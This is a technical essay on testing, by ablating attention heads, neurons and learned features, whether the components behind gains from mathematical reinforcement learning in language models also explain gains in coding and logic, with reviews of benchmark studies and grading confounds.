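# Testing whether components behind mathematical reinforcement learning gains also support coding and logic: ablation across domains

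## What does the test ask, and how does it work?

Many large language models undergo reinforcement learning on mathematics late in their training. The model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models that go through this stage get better at mathematics. Many also get better at writing code, which they did not practise during that stage, and some get better at logic puzzles.

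In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models that could already reason at length, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on about 49,000 mathematics problems and no code. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the smaller model rose from 37.6% to 44.4% and the larger from 53.1% to 58.9%. Scores improved in every programming topic, including those with little mathematics.

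Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not always improve coding. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models from different families on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench. Gemma-3-12B-IT rose only from 30.5% to 30.8%, and got worse on a second coding benchmark. When coding does improve, the gain still needs an explanation.

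Training a model on mathematics may improve its coding because both draw on the same reasoning machinery inside the network, which the training strengthened. Alternatively, the model may have learned to put its answer where the grading program looks for it, or to write for longer before answering. Benchmark scores cannot separate these explanations, because a point gained through tidier formatting counts the same as a point gained through better reasoning. The test is therefore to find the internal parts behind the gain on mathematics, disable them, and measure what happens to coding and logic.

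### The parts one can disable

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers (1,536 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B) that it updates through a stack of layers. This list is called the *residual stream*. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, follow earlier work in treating it as a shared communication channel, where each part of the network reads from the stream, does a computation, and adds its result back. Because each part contributes one term to a sum, an experimenter can remove that term and let the rest of the network run.

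Two kinds of components write to the stream. An *attention head* brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, it might carry a price from the first line of a word problem to the line where the model multiplies. An *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token's list separately and contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which computes a single number. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

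Researchers who doubt that single neurons are the natural unit of analysis often use *learned features* instead. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. Each entry is a feature. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which only 32 can be active at once. Some of these features respond to arithmetic operators, and others respond to the start of a new step in a solution.

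A *component*, for the purposes of the test, is any head, block, neuron or feature that one can disable separately.

### What mathematical RL rewards

Current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps as ordinary text before they answer, which is called *chain-of-thought*. Mathematical RL usually rewards only the final answer, regardless of the quality of those steps. For AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues used a program that extracts the model's boxed final answer, compares it with the known answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

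The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16. Each solution gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 solutions out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes every token in the solutions with positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely.

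GRPO gives the same credit to the step that solved the problem, the line break after it, and the "wait, let me check" before it. Training can therefore strengthen anything that tends to accompany correct answers, so the mundane explanations deserve serious consideration.

### The test in four steps

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activity with a value that lacks the information it carried, and then measuring the effect. The natural measure is the drop in *pass rate*, the share of sampled answers to a problem that are correct. The *base model* is the network before mathematical RL, and the *RL model* is the same network afterwards.

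1. **Find the math gain set.** These are the components that contribute to the *improvement* on mathematics. Importance for mathematics is not enough, since a head that reads digits may have mattered just as much before the training.
2. **Choose a replacement value.** The options are zero, the component's average over a reference set of inputs, or its value on some other input. The choice can change the result.
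3. **Ablate the math gain set on the target tasks.** The RL model works through coding and logic problems with the set disabled, and the experimenter records how far the pass rate falls.
4. **Compare with controls.** A *random control set*, with the same number, type and depth of components, reveals how much harm any lesion of that size does. A *control task*, about as hard as the target tasks but with no need for the reasoning under study, reveals whether the harm is selective.

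### Four explanations and the drops they predict

If RL strengthened components for reasoning that mathematics, coding and logic all need, such as keeping track of cases, then ablating the math gain set should lower performance on all three, and by more than ablating the random control set does. It should also remove most of the gain on coding, without harming performance on the control task.

A component would pass the test whether it carries out a good method or only makes the model more likely to choose one. On one programming problem, Cheng and colleagues found that the base model used three methods across 16 answers, while the RL model used the same method, based on binary search, in all 16.

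Alternatively, the math gain set might serve mathematics only. Ablating it would then reduce performance in mathematics but not in coding or logic, and the coding gain would have to come from other components. Du and colleagues found what appears to be such a case. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by mathematical RL, ablating a small set of arithmetic features cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Accuracy on a logical-deduction test stayed essentially the same, even though the arithmetic features were also active on the logic problems. Ablation is therefore necessary because a component can be active during a task without being needed for it.

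Other components are general ones that every task needs, so disabling them hurts mathematics, coding, logic and the control task alike. Li and Subramani identified the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, then ablated each task's set on all six tasks. With one of their two selection methods, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more when they ablated its own set than when they ablated another task's set. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. A reader could mistake such drops for evidence that addition and science questions share a special mechanism, when both simply need a working network. A control task is needed to catch this mistake. Comparison with a random set of components is not enough, because on most tasks ablating the selected components did more damage than ablating random ones.

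The last explanation is that the math gain set controls the form of the output, such as the answer format. Du and colleagues describe a word problem on which the base model reached the correct answer, 7, but scored nothing because it left off the tag that the grader required. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag. They then added the features that RL had amplified, which mostly concern formatting, to the base model's activity. The share of answers that were both correct and properly tagged rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level of the RL model (17.5%). The share of correct answers with or without the tag rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. If the math gain set is made of components like these, ablation will lower scores wherever the grader is strict about format. That can include coding, where the grader has to find the program inside a marked block. Scores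 should drop little or not at all under a lenient grader, which accepts the answer wherever it appears.

The other version concerns length and is harder to deal with. Qwen3 models can answer either in a thinking mode, with a long chain of thought, or in a non-thinking mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such models mathematical RL in the non-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" increased from 1.3 per answer to 13. Zhu and colleagues then identified the eight-dimensional subspace of each layer's activations that best separates the two modes, and replaced the RL model's values in that subspace with the original model's. This removed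 75% of the gain. RL seems mostly to have partly reactivated the thinking mode the model already had.

Ablating components that make the model write more should lower scores on mathematics, coding and logic together, since all three benefit from long answers. Ablating components for shared reasoning should produce nearly the same pattern. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning, because checking one's work is surely part of reasoning well. But a component that makes the model write more is different from one that makes the writing correct. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to record the length of answers as well as their correctness, and include a control task that also calls for long answers.

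| The math gain set serves | Mathematics | Coding and logic | Control task | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reasoning | falls | fall | holds | drop remains at equal answer length and under a lenient grader |
| Mathematics only | falls | hold | holds | coding gain survives the ablation |
| Every task | falls | fall | falls | base model suffers about as much as the RL model |
| Answer format | falls | fall if the grader is strict | falls if it demands the same format | drop shrinks under a lenient grader |
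| Long output | falls | fall | falls only if it needs long answers | answers get shorter |

Actual results will be less tidy than the table, because a single math gain set can mix components of several kinds.

### Lesions in brains and in networks

The reasoning behind the test comes from neuropsychology, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose after damage to it. If damage to region A impairs ability X and spares ability Y, the patient shows a *single dissociation*. If damage to region B in another patient impairs Y and spares X, the two cases together make a *double dissociation*.

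The classic example is language. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could barely speak but understood what others said to them. Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently, in jumbled sentences, and understood very little. Post-mortems found the damage in different areas. The opposite pattern in Wernicke's patients rules out an explanation that Broca's patients alone would have left open, that speaking is simply harder than understanding and so any brain damage affects it first. The same concern about difficulty applies to coding tasks that are harder than their controls.

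Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this method to six language models and 46 tasks. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activity with its value on a nearly identical problem with a different answer. This lowered performance by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language and physical reasoning showed a fair double dissociation. Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning mostly intact, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons led the models to wrong conclusions but left their grammar good.

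In that study, mathematics, logic and code comprehension all belonged to a single domain, formal reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one task in the domain lowered scores on the domain's other tasks by 32.0 points on average, compared with 3.0 points on tasks outside it. This gives some support to the idea of shared reasoning. But the study examined models only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the shared neurons are the ones that mathematical RL made more effective.

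The strongest inferences in neuropsychology come from damage that impairs one ability and spares another, whereas the case for shared reasoning needs ablation to impair mathematics and coding together. A stroke can impair two unrelated abilities by destroying neighbouring brain regions. Similarly, a large math gain set might contain some heads that serve mathematics and others, included by a noisy selection, that serve coding. Smaller sets reduce this risk, as does a second ablation, chosen for the control task, that harms that task and spares both mathematics and coding.

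### Why open weights and both checkpoints

Ablating a component requires overwriting its activity while the model is running. A commercial service that returns only text does not allow this, so outside researchers can run the test only on models with published weights.

Researchers also need to test the model from before mathematical RL. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) identified 46 attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that mattered more for olympiad-style problems than for simple arithmetic. Setting all 46 to zero lowered GSM8K accuracy by 86.0 and 84.2 points in two RL models, but it also lowered the base model's accuracy by 81.0 points, from 81.2% to 0.2%. The heads were therefore already essential before RL, and someone who tested only the RL models might have wrongly attributed their importance to the training.

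Chen and colleagues infer that RL uses this pathway but did not create it. That seems right for the heads as a whole, though the evidence is weaker for the gain itself. RL had added only a few points on GSM8K, and an ablation that destroys almost all performance cannot show where those points came from. The ablation was also so crude that the grader could no longer extract an answer from 73% to 88% of the outputs. A gentler ablation would be more informative.

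The test compares the gap between the RL model and its base model with and without the ablation. For example, the smaller AceReason-Nemotron model scored 44.4% on LiveCodeBench, 6.8 points above its base model's 37.6%. If ablation lowered the RL model to 38% and the base model to 37%, only one point of the gain would remain, so most of it would have depended on the ablated components. If ablation instead lowered the RL model to 24% and the base model to 17%, both scores would fall much further, but the gap would still be 7 points. In that case, the components would matter for coding, but the gain would not depend on them.

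Finally, mathematical RL should be the only difference between the two checkpoints. Comparing a public base model with its public "instruct" version doesn't isolate mathematical RL, as Du and colleagues point out, because the instruct version has usually also had supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate worked solutions). RL and fine-tuning can have opposite effects on coding. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics problems. RL raised its LiveCodeBench score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions lowered it to 21.9% or 23.5%, depending on the style of the solutions. Training after mathematical RL can also confound the comparison. The AceReason-Nemotron recipe follows mathematical RL with RL on code, so the checkpoint to study is the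 one saved between the two rounds.

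## Does mathematical RL improve coding and logic in the first place?

Ablation can explain a gain in coding only if coding improved after mathematical RL. Suppose a model's coding score stays the same after RL, but disabling the math gain set makes the model much worse at coding. This would show that coding uses those components, but not that RL strengthened anything the two subjects share. Gemma-3-12B-IT would therefore be a poor choice, because it gained only 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

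The gain also has to exceed the noise. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, contains 164 short programming problems. If a model solves about 70% of them with one attempt each, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. A three-point gain is about five problems, which is too few to tell whether an ablation removed half of the gain.

### Two surveys with different conclusions

Besides their comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning, Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (coding, science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. For each group, they averaged the model's relative gains over its base. If group $g$ has $n_g$ benchmarks, and the base scores $s_b$ on benchmark $b$ while the trained model scores $t_b$,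 the average gain is:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{t_b - s_b}{s_b}$$

Their Transferability Index is the gain in another group as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means that other reasoning improved half as much as mathematics, in relative terms. All six RL models listed scored above zero on other reasoning, but so did eight of the nine fine-tuned models. The two methods differed more on tasks that need little reasoning, where all nine fine-tuned models got worse and five of the six RL models improved.

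However, the index is a poor guide to coding. In the controlled comparison, mathematical RL raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on ACPBench, a planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 37% on LiveCodeBench. The index calculated from the published scores is about 84 (Huan and colleagues report 79.6), but it drops to about 15 without ACPBench. One of the fine-tuned models has an index of 741.5 even though it got worse at coding, because it improved greatly on ACPBench and only slightly in mathematics. For the ablation test, it's better to look at the change on each benchmark separately.

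In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from on 16 benchmarks. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the domains it trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. They then trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on code and one on knowledge questions. The mathematics version gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere.

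But "elsewhere" covers law, medicine and finance as well as code. The same model improved from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench, from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval, and from 47.4% to 51.4% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Its largest drop was on a finance benchmark, from 52.0% to 44.7%. Both studies found that mathematical RL can help with coding. Their results differ mainly in how far the benefits extend beyond it.

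The two studies also started from different models, which probably explains why the gains in the second are so much smaller. Huan and colleagues began with a freshly pretrained model. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such models, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from a stronger model's long solutions. It scored 84.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before mathematical RL. A freshly pretrained model has more to learn, including how to answer questions. After mathematical RL, the model of Huan and colleagues also improved from 10.0% to 28.2% on a test of conversational question answering, which needs no mathematics.

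Averages over existing models can also mislead. Hu and colleagues report that models with RL on mathematics alone gained an average of 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in coding. Much of the coding gain comes from one model, OREAL-7B, which rose from 20.4% to 80.9% on MBPP while getting slightly worse at mathematics. The starting model was probably writing programs in a form that the grader couldn't read, which would explain the jump better than improved mathematical reasoning would. The larger OREAL-32B fell from 65.2% to 10.4% on HumanEval but barely changed on LiveCodeBench.

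Neither study settles whether larger models transfer better. Hu and colleagues conclude that they don't, but one of their comparisons changes the base model along with the size, and the size effect they describe in the text (16.5%) doesn't match the one in their table (1.58 points). In the survey by Huan and colleagues, three Qwen2.5 models from the SimpleRL project show no trend with size, with indices of 93.7 at 1.5 billion parameters, 10.0 at 7 billion and 59.9 at 14 billion.

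### Coding gains are larger than logic gains, but less consistent

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest coding gains. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems raised its score from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. The same method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.8 points on HumanEval and 5.2 points on MBPP.

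In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that mathematical RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score on HumanEval from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2%. The prompts seem a likelier cause of this split than the one Li and colleagues suggest, which is that mathematics and coding require different reasoning. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so that difference doesn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. But the model was given three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none for HumanEval, and the paper warns elsewhere that a mismatch between training and test prompts can severely lower scores.

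For logic, the most useful evidence concerns knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out which are which. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on 700 of these puzzles rose from 21.3% to 30.3%. Li and colleagues found almost the same gain in their own model, from 17.9% to 26.7%. A nine-point gain on 700 puzzles is well above the noise, so an ablation could plausibly trace it. It is still much smaller than the gain from direct practice, since the model reached 97.7% when Yang and colleagues trained it on the puzzles themselves.

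Li and colleagues also report that mathematical RL raised the score on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, from 0.3% to 21.5%. But RL on code raised the same score to 31.2%. Since training on either subject produced such a large gain, the model may have scored near zero at first simply because it didn't give its answers in the required form.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides evidence of transfer from mathematics using a different measure, a statistical guarantee about accuracy on new problems. Of the four training domains, only mathematics improved this guarantee in every other domain, including SQL, a language for querying databases.

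### The gain may not depend on mathematics

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts, such as requests for travel advice. They scored the answers with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, instead of checking whether they were correct. The resulting model scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and 82.3% on HumanEval, almost the same as the model with mathematical RL (79.8% and 82.9%). Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the mathematics comparison has little overlap between training and test topics. The coding comparison has more, because 24% of the prompts were about technology and computing.

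Yang and colleagues saw something similar. RL on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised MATH-500 accuracy by 24.2 points, compared with 25.7 for RL on mathematics.

Perhaps any such training strengthens general reasoning, or perhaps these base models already reason well and almost any RL teaches them to answer in a usable way. To investigate this, we can test whether the math gain set also supports the coding gain of the model trained with RL on chat. If it does, then mathematics was only one of several ways to strengthen those components.

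### Strict and lenient scoring

Studies by Yin and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues both tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, but their starting scores are very different. Yin and colleagues report 71.6%, while Yang and colleagues report 40.6% at the first step of mathematical RL, when the model had barely changed. Differences in prompts, sampling or grading must account for most of this gap. The starting score affects the reported gain, which was 8.2 points in Yin's study and 25.7 in Yang's.

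To separate better answers from better presentation, Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. *Strict* scoring requires the correct answer inside the tag or box that the training rewarded. *Lenient* scoring accepts the correct answer without the wrapper, taking the last number in the text if necessary. They also recorded the *tag rate*, the share of outputs with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer was right. The three are related approximately by:

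$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500. Strict accuracy rose by 13 percentage points but lenient accuracy by only 3, so most of what transferred in that short run was the answer format. In four other short runs with different data or a different algorithm, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4 to 12 points, while lenient accuracy changed by between −2 and +4. This was transfer from easier to harder mathematics, and one would expect reasoning to transfer more easily there than to code.

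Longer training did improve the answers themselves. In a run of 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, the tag rate from 10.8% to 98.3%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. If the model had only learned to add the tag, its strict accuracy would have reached about 29.5% (0.300 × 0.983). So formatting alone accounts for roughly 24 of the 36 points gained in strict accuracy. This split is somewhat arbitrary because the two factors multiply, so it's best to report lenient accuracy and the tag rate side by side.

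Format doesn't explain every gain. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning in a bad format. Mathematical RL reduced these to 0.6% and reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%. The answers didn't get much longer either. The median answer to a MATH-500 problem had 433 to 557 tokens across all their RL runs, compared with 466 for the base model. This is good evidence of better mathematical reasoning, though they didn't sort the coding errors in the same way.

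Formatting can have a large effect on coding scores. Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the characters "\n" where its program needed a line break, so the program wouldn't run. When Yin and colleagues converted these characters into real line breaks, its MBPP score rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. The RL models gained at most 0.8 points from the same repair. Mathematical RL improved the repaired score by about 23 points, but the improvement would have looked like 55 points without the repair.

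Even the repaired score may underestimate the base model's coding ability. The base model solved 32.9% of HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but overtook that model after RL. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so other formatting failures probably remain.

The experimenter should measure gains under both strict and lenient grading before ablating anything, because disabling components that only format the answer can look like damage to shared reasoning. A target task is suitable only if mathematical RL improves its lenient score as well as its strict one. For code, the lenient grader should look for a program anywhere in the output and fix trivial formatting errors before running the tests. For logic puzzles, it should accept a correct solution in any layout.

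Another check is to compare the RL model with the base model when the base model has a few worked examples in its prompt. Du and colleagues found that such examples raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, they raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4%. The gain that remains after such prompting is a better candidate for ablation, since the base model could not get it from worked examples alone.

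### Which models permit the test?

The experimenter needs a public base model, a version of it after RL on mathematics alone, and a lenient gain on coding or logic. RL changes a model less than fine-tuning does, which helps because a given component is then more likely to do the same job in both versions. Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved each model's next-token predictions from those of the base model. On MATH-500, the divergence was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after fine-tuning on solutions written without a thinking mode. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics did less damage in other domains than fine-tuning on the same problems, although it brought smaller gains in mathematics.

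| RL model | Starting checkpoint | Evidence of transfer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B (RL) | Qwen3-14B-Base | LiveCodeBench rose from 29.7% to 40.6% | lenient scores and a logic test |
| SimpleRL, 1.5B to 14B | Qwen2.5 base models, Llama-3.1-8B | index of 10.0 to 93.7 for other reasoning | consistent transfer across sizes |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | index of 15.8 for other reasoning | strong transfer; its size also makes ablation expensive |
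| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5% to 23.0% | a freshly pretrained starting point |
| AceReason-Nemotron, after mathematics only | models that could already reason at length | LiveCodeBench rose by 6.8 points (7B) and 5.8 points (14B) | a freshly pretrained starting point |

Huan and colleagues' UniReason looks like the best candidate for coding. Its coding gain is large, LiveCodeBench is harder to improve through formatting alone than a set of short exercises, and the model can be compared with two fine-tuned versions of the same base. SimpleRL is more useful for checking whether a result holds across model sizes and families, but the index pools coding with science and planning, so one would have to establish the coding gain first.

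DeepScaleR is small and takes little compute to study, and it can be compared with STILL-3-1.5B-preview, which also had RL on mathematics from the same starting checkpoint. In tests by Hu and colleagues, both models gained 4 to 5 points in mathematics, but STILL-3 stayed at 17.5% on LiveCodeBench and got slightly worse on HumanEval. If ablating the math gain set harms coding just as much in STILL-3 as in DeepScaleR, then that harm is not evidence that the set explains DeepScaleR's coding improvement.

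An experimenter can also train a suitable pair. The mathematical RL run by Yin and colleagues on the 4-billion-parameter model took 2.6 hours on eight GPUs. With runs this small, one could train several copies from different random seeds, save checkpoints during training, and train a chat version of the same base for comparison. The checkpoints need careful selection. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model's HumanEval score was 7.3%, far below the base model's 58.5%, even though its mathematics had improved. In the full run, the score was 81.1% after five passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format, so an ablation at that stage would provide little evidence about reasoning.

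## How are the components behind the mathematical gain found?

Once an experimenter has a suitable pair of models, they need to find the math gain set. Several methods can find components that matter for mathematics, but most were designed for a single model, so a component can rank highly even if it did the same job before RL.

### Important for mathematics, or for the gain?

For example, a head that copies numbers from the problem into the solution may matter as much to the base model as to the RL model. If it does, it does not belong in the math gain set.

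A *gain score* separates the two kinds of importance. Let $A_{\text{RL}}$ and $A_{\text{base}}$ be the accuracy of the two models on mathematics, and let the superscript $-S$ mark accuracy with the set $S$ ablated. Then:

$$G(S) = \left(A_{\text{RL}} - A_{\text{RL}}^{-S}\right) - \left(A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{base}}^{-S}\right)$$

Suppose ablation lowers the RL model from 70% to 50% and the base model from 50% to 30%. Each loses 20 points, so the gain score is zero. The set matters a great deal for mathematics, but ablating it leaves the RL model's 20-point lead unchanged. If the base model had fallen only to 45%, the score would be 15, because the lead would have shrunk from 20 points to 5.

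The score is misleading when the base model is weak, since a model that solves 5% of the problems can lose at most 5 points. If an ablation halves both models' accuracy, from 40% to 20% for the trained model and from 5% to 2.5% for the base model, the gain score is 17.5 points. That makes the ablated components look responsible for half of the improvement, although both models lost the same proportion of their accuracy.

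A very destructive ablation causes the same problem. If it reduces both models' accuracy to zero, the gap between them disappears and the gain score equals the entire gain, whatever the ablated components do. For example, the 46 heads from CircuitLens have gain scores of 5.0 and 3.2 points on GSM8K in the two RL models, roughly everything RL added, even though the base model already needed these heads. A gain score is therefore reliable only if both models still solve a fair share of the problems after the ablation.

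The best remedy is to use problems that the base model sometimes solves, and to estimate its pass rate from many samples. Du and colleagues collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). The base model therefore scores zero on these problems, and ablation cannot lower that score. But when they sampled 64 answers to each problem, its average pass rate was 23.5%, and it solved every problem at least once. Converting pass rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, also helps. The halving example then gives a loss of 0.98 for the RL model and 0.72 for the base model, instead of 20 and 2.5 percentage points.

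The experimenter first needs to draw up a shortlist of components, using a method that takes less computation than calculating the gain score of every one. They can then calculate the gain score for the shortlist as a whole. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 784 heads, and ablating each of them in both models, with 8 answers to each of 200 problems, would take about 2.5 million solutions. Testing heads one at a time would also miss those that can stand in for each other, since ablating either one alone does little.

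### Comparing circuits before and after training

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) mapped the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before mathematical RL and after every 100 training steps. It called an attention head *emergent* if the head appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

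To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores each connection, or edge, from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a "clean" input that brings out the behaviour, and on a "corrupted" input that does not.
2. Measure how much $u$'s output differs between the two runs. Call this difference $\Delta z_u$.
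3. Calculate how sensitive the model's prediction is to a small change in what $v$ receives. Do this for a series of blends between the corrupted and the clean input, and take the average.
4. Multiply the difference by the average sensitivity.

In symbols, let $g_v(\alpha)$ be the sensitivity at $v$ when the input is a blend of $\alpha$ parts clean and $1-\alpha$ parts corrupted. It is the gradient, with respect to what $v$ receives, of the distance between the model's predictions on the clean input and on the blend. With $m$ blends, the edge's score is:

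$$s_{uv} = \frac{\Delta z_u \cdot \left[\,g_v(1/m) + g_v(2/m) + \dots + g_v(1)\,\right]}{m}$$

This attribution method is fast because one batch of gradient calculations scores every edge at once. The scores estimate what an intervention would do, and other attribution methods can pick out different heads. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then discarded the weaker ones.

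The base model's circuit contained 56 attention heads. GRPO added 19 in training on a large collection of mathematics problems and 20 in training on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning added 34. Most of the heads from supervised fine-tuning stayed in the circuit, but GRPO repeatedly added and removed heads, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which heads are added during training and dropped if they don't help.

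Heads may also seem to vanish and return because of how the circuit is defined. A head belongs to the circuit only if its edges score above a cutoff, so a head that scores close to the cutoff will seem to come and go even if its role barely changes. Park and colleagues also measured each head's change in importance on a continuous scale, but they averaged it over the GRPO checkpoints, so this measurement can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an experimenter should not take the math gain set from a single checkpoint. Heads that appear at several late checkpoints are safer candidates.

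The evidence that the emergent heads produce the gain from GRPO is weak, because Park and colleagues never ablated these heads in an RL model. Instead, they took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps on GSM8K and scaled their activity up or down in the base model. Halving the activity lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised it from 56% to 63% on MATH and from 38.5% to 42.1% on AMC, an easier competition than AIME. Increasing the activity by 30% also lowered AIME accuracy to 3.3% and raised MATH accuracy, to 60.2%, but AMC accuracy fell to 30.1%. If these heads helped with AIME in proportion to their activity, strengthening them should not have had the same effect as weakening them. Each AIME drop is also only three problems out of 30.

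They ablated emergent heads in two distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and a set of "reasoning heads" in the corresponding base models. This makes it possible to estimate a gain score, but only roughly, because the sets had 5 to 10 heads in the distilled models and about 5 in the base models.

| Size | Benchmark | Distilled model, before and after ablation | Base model, before and after ablation | Estimated gain score |
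|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 26.6 | 13.3 → 9.0 | −0.9 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 26.6 → 16.6 | 4.7 → 4.6 | +9.9 |
| 1.5B | AMC | 66.2 → 59.0 | 38.5 → 35.6 | +4.3 |
| 1.5B | GPQA | 18.6 → 17.1 | 9.7 → 7.8 | −0.4 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 53.3 | 13.3 → 6.7 | −19.9 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 43.3 → 46.6 | 10.0 → 10.0 | −3.3 |
| 7B | AMC | 81.9 → 78.3 | 32.5 → 43.3 | +14.4 |
| 7B | GPQA | 35.3 → 35.8 | 15.1 → 20.2 | +4.6 |

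The scores follow no consistent pattern. On three of the four benchmarks, the distilled 7B model did better without its reasoning heads. The largest positive score, on AMC, comes mostly from an improvement in the ablated base model. In Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode, ablating heads specific to that mode also raised the model's score on MATH from 81.4% to 83.6% and on GPQA from 44.9% to 49.4%, but lowered it on AMC from 67.4% to 61.4%. Park and colleagues suggest that surplus heads can interfere with performance, which is possible, but some of these changes are surely noise.

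The choice of inputs is a more basic problem. For the trained model, the clean input contained the opening of one of its own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted input contained a base model's opening, such as "We'll use Python to help us". These differ mainly in style. EAP-IG multiplies by the difference between the two runs, so a head that produces the same output in both scores zero even if the mathematics depends on it heavily, while a head that responds to a chatty tone can score highly. For the base model, Park and colleagues reversed the roles of the two inputs, so part of the difference between the circuits may come from the inputs rather than the training.

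The emergent heads may therefore partly track a style of writing. One could check this by repeating the procedure on questions about history or cooking, with the same two kinds of opening. Any head that emerges again is probably tracking the style.

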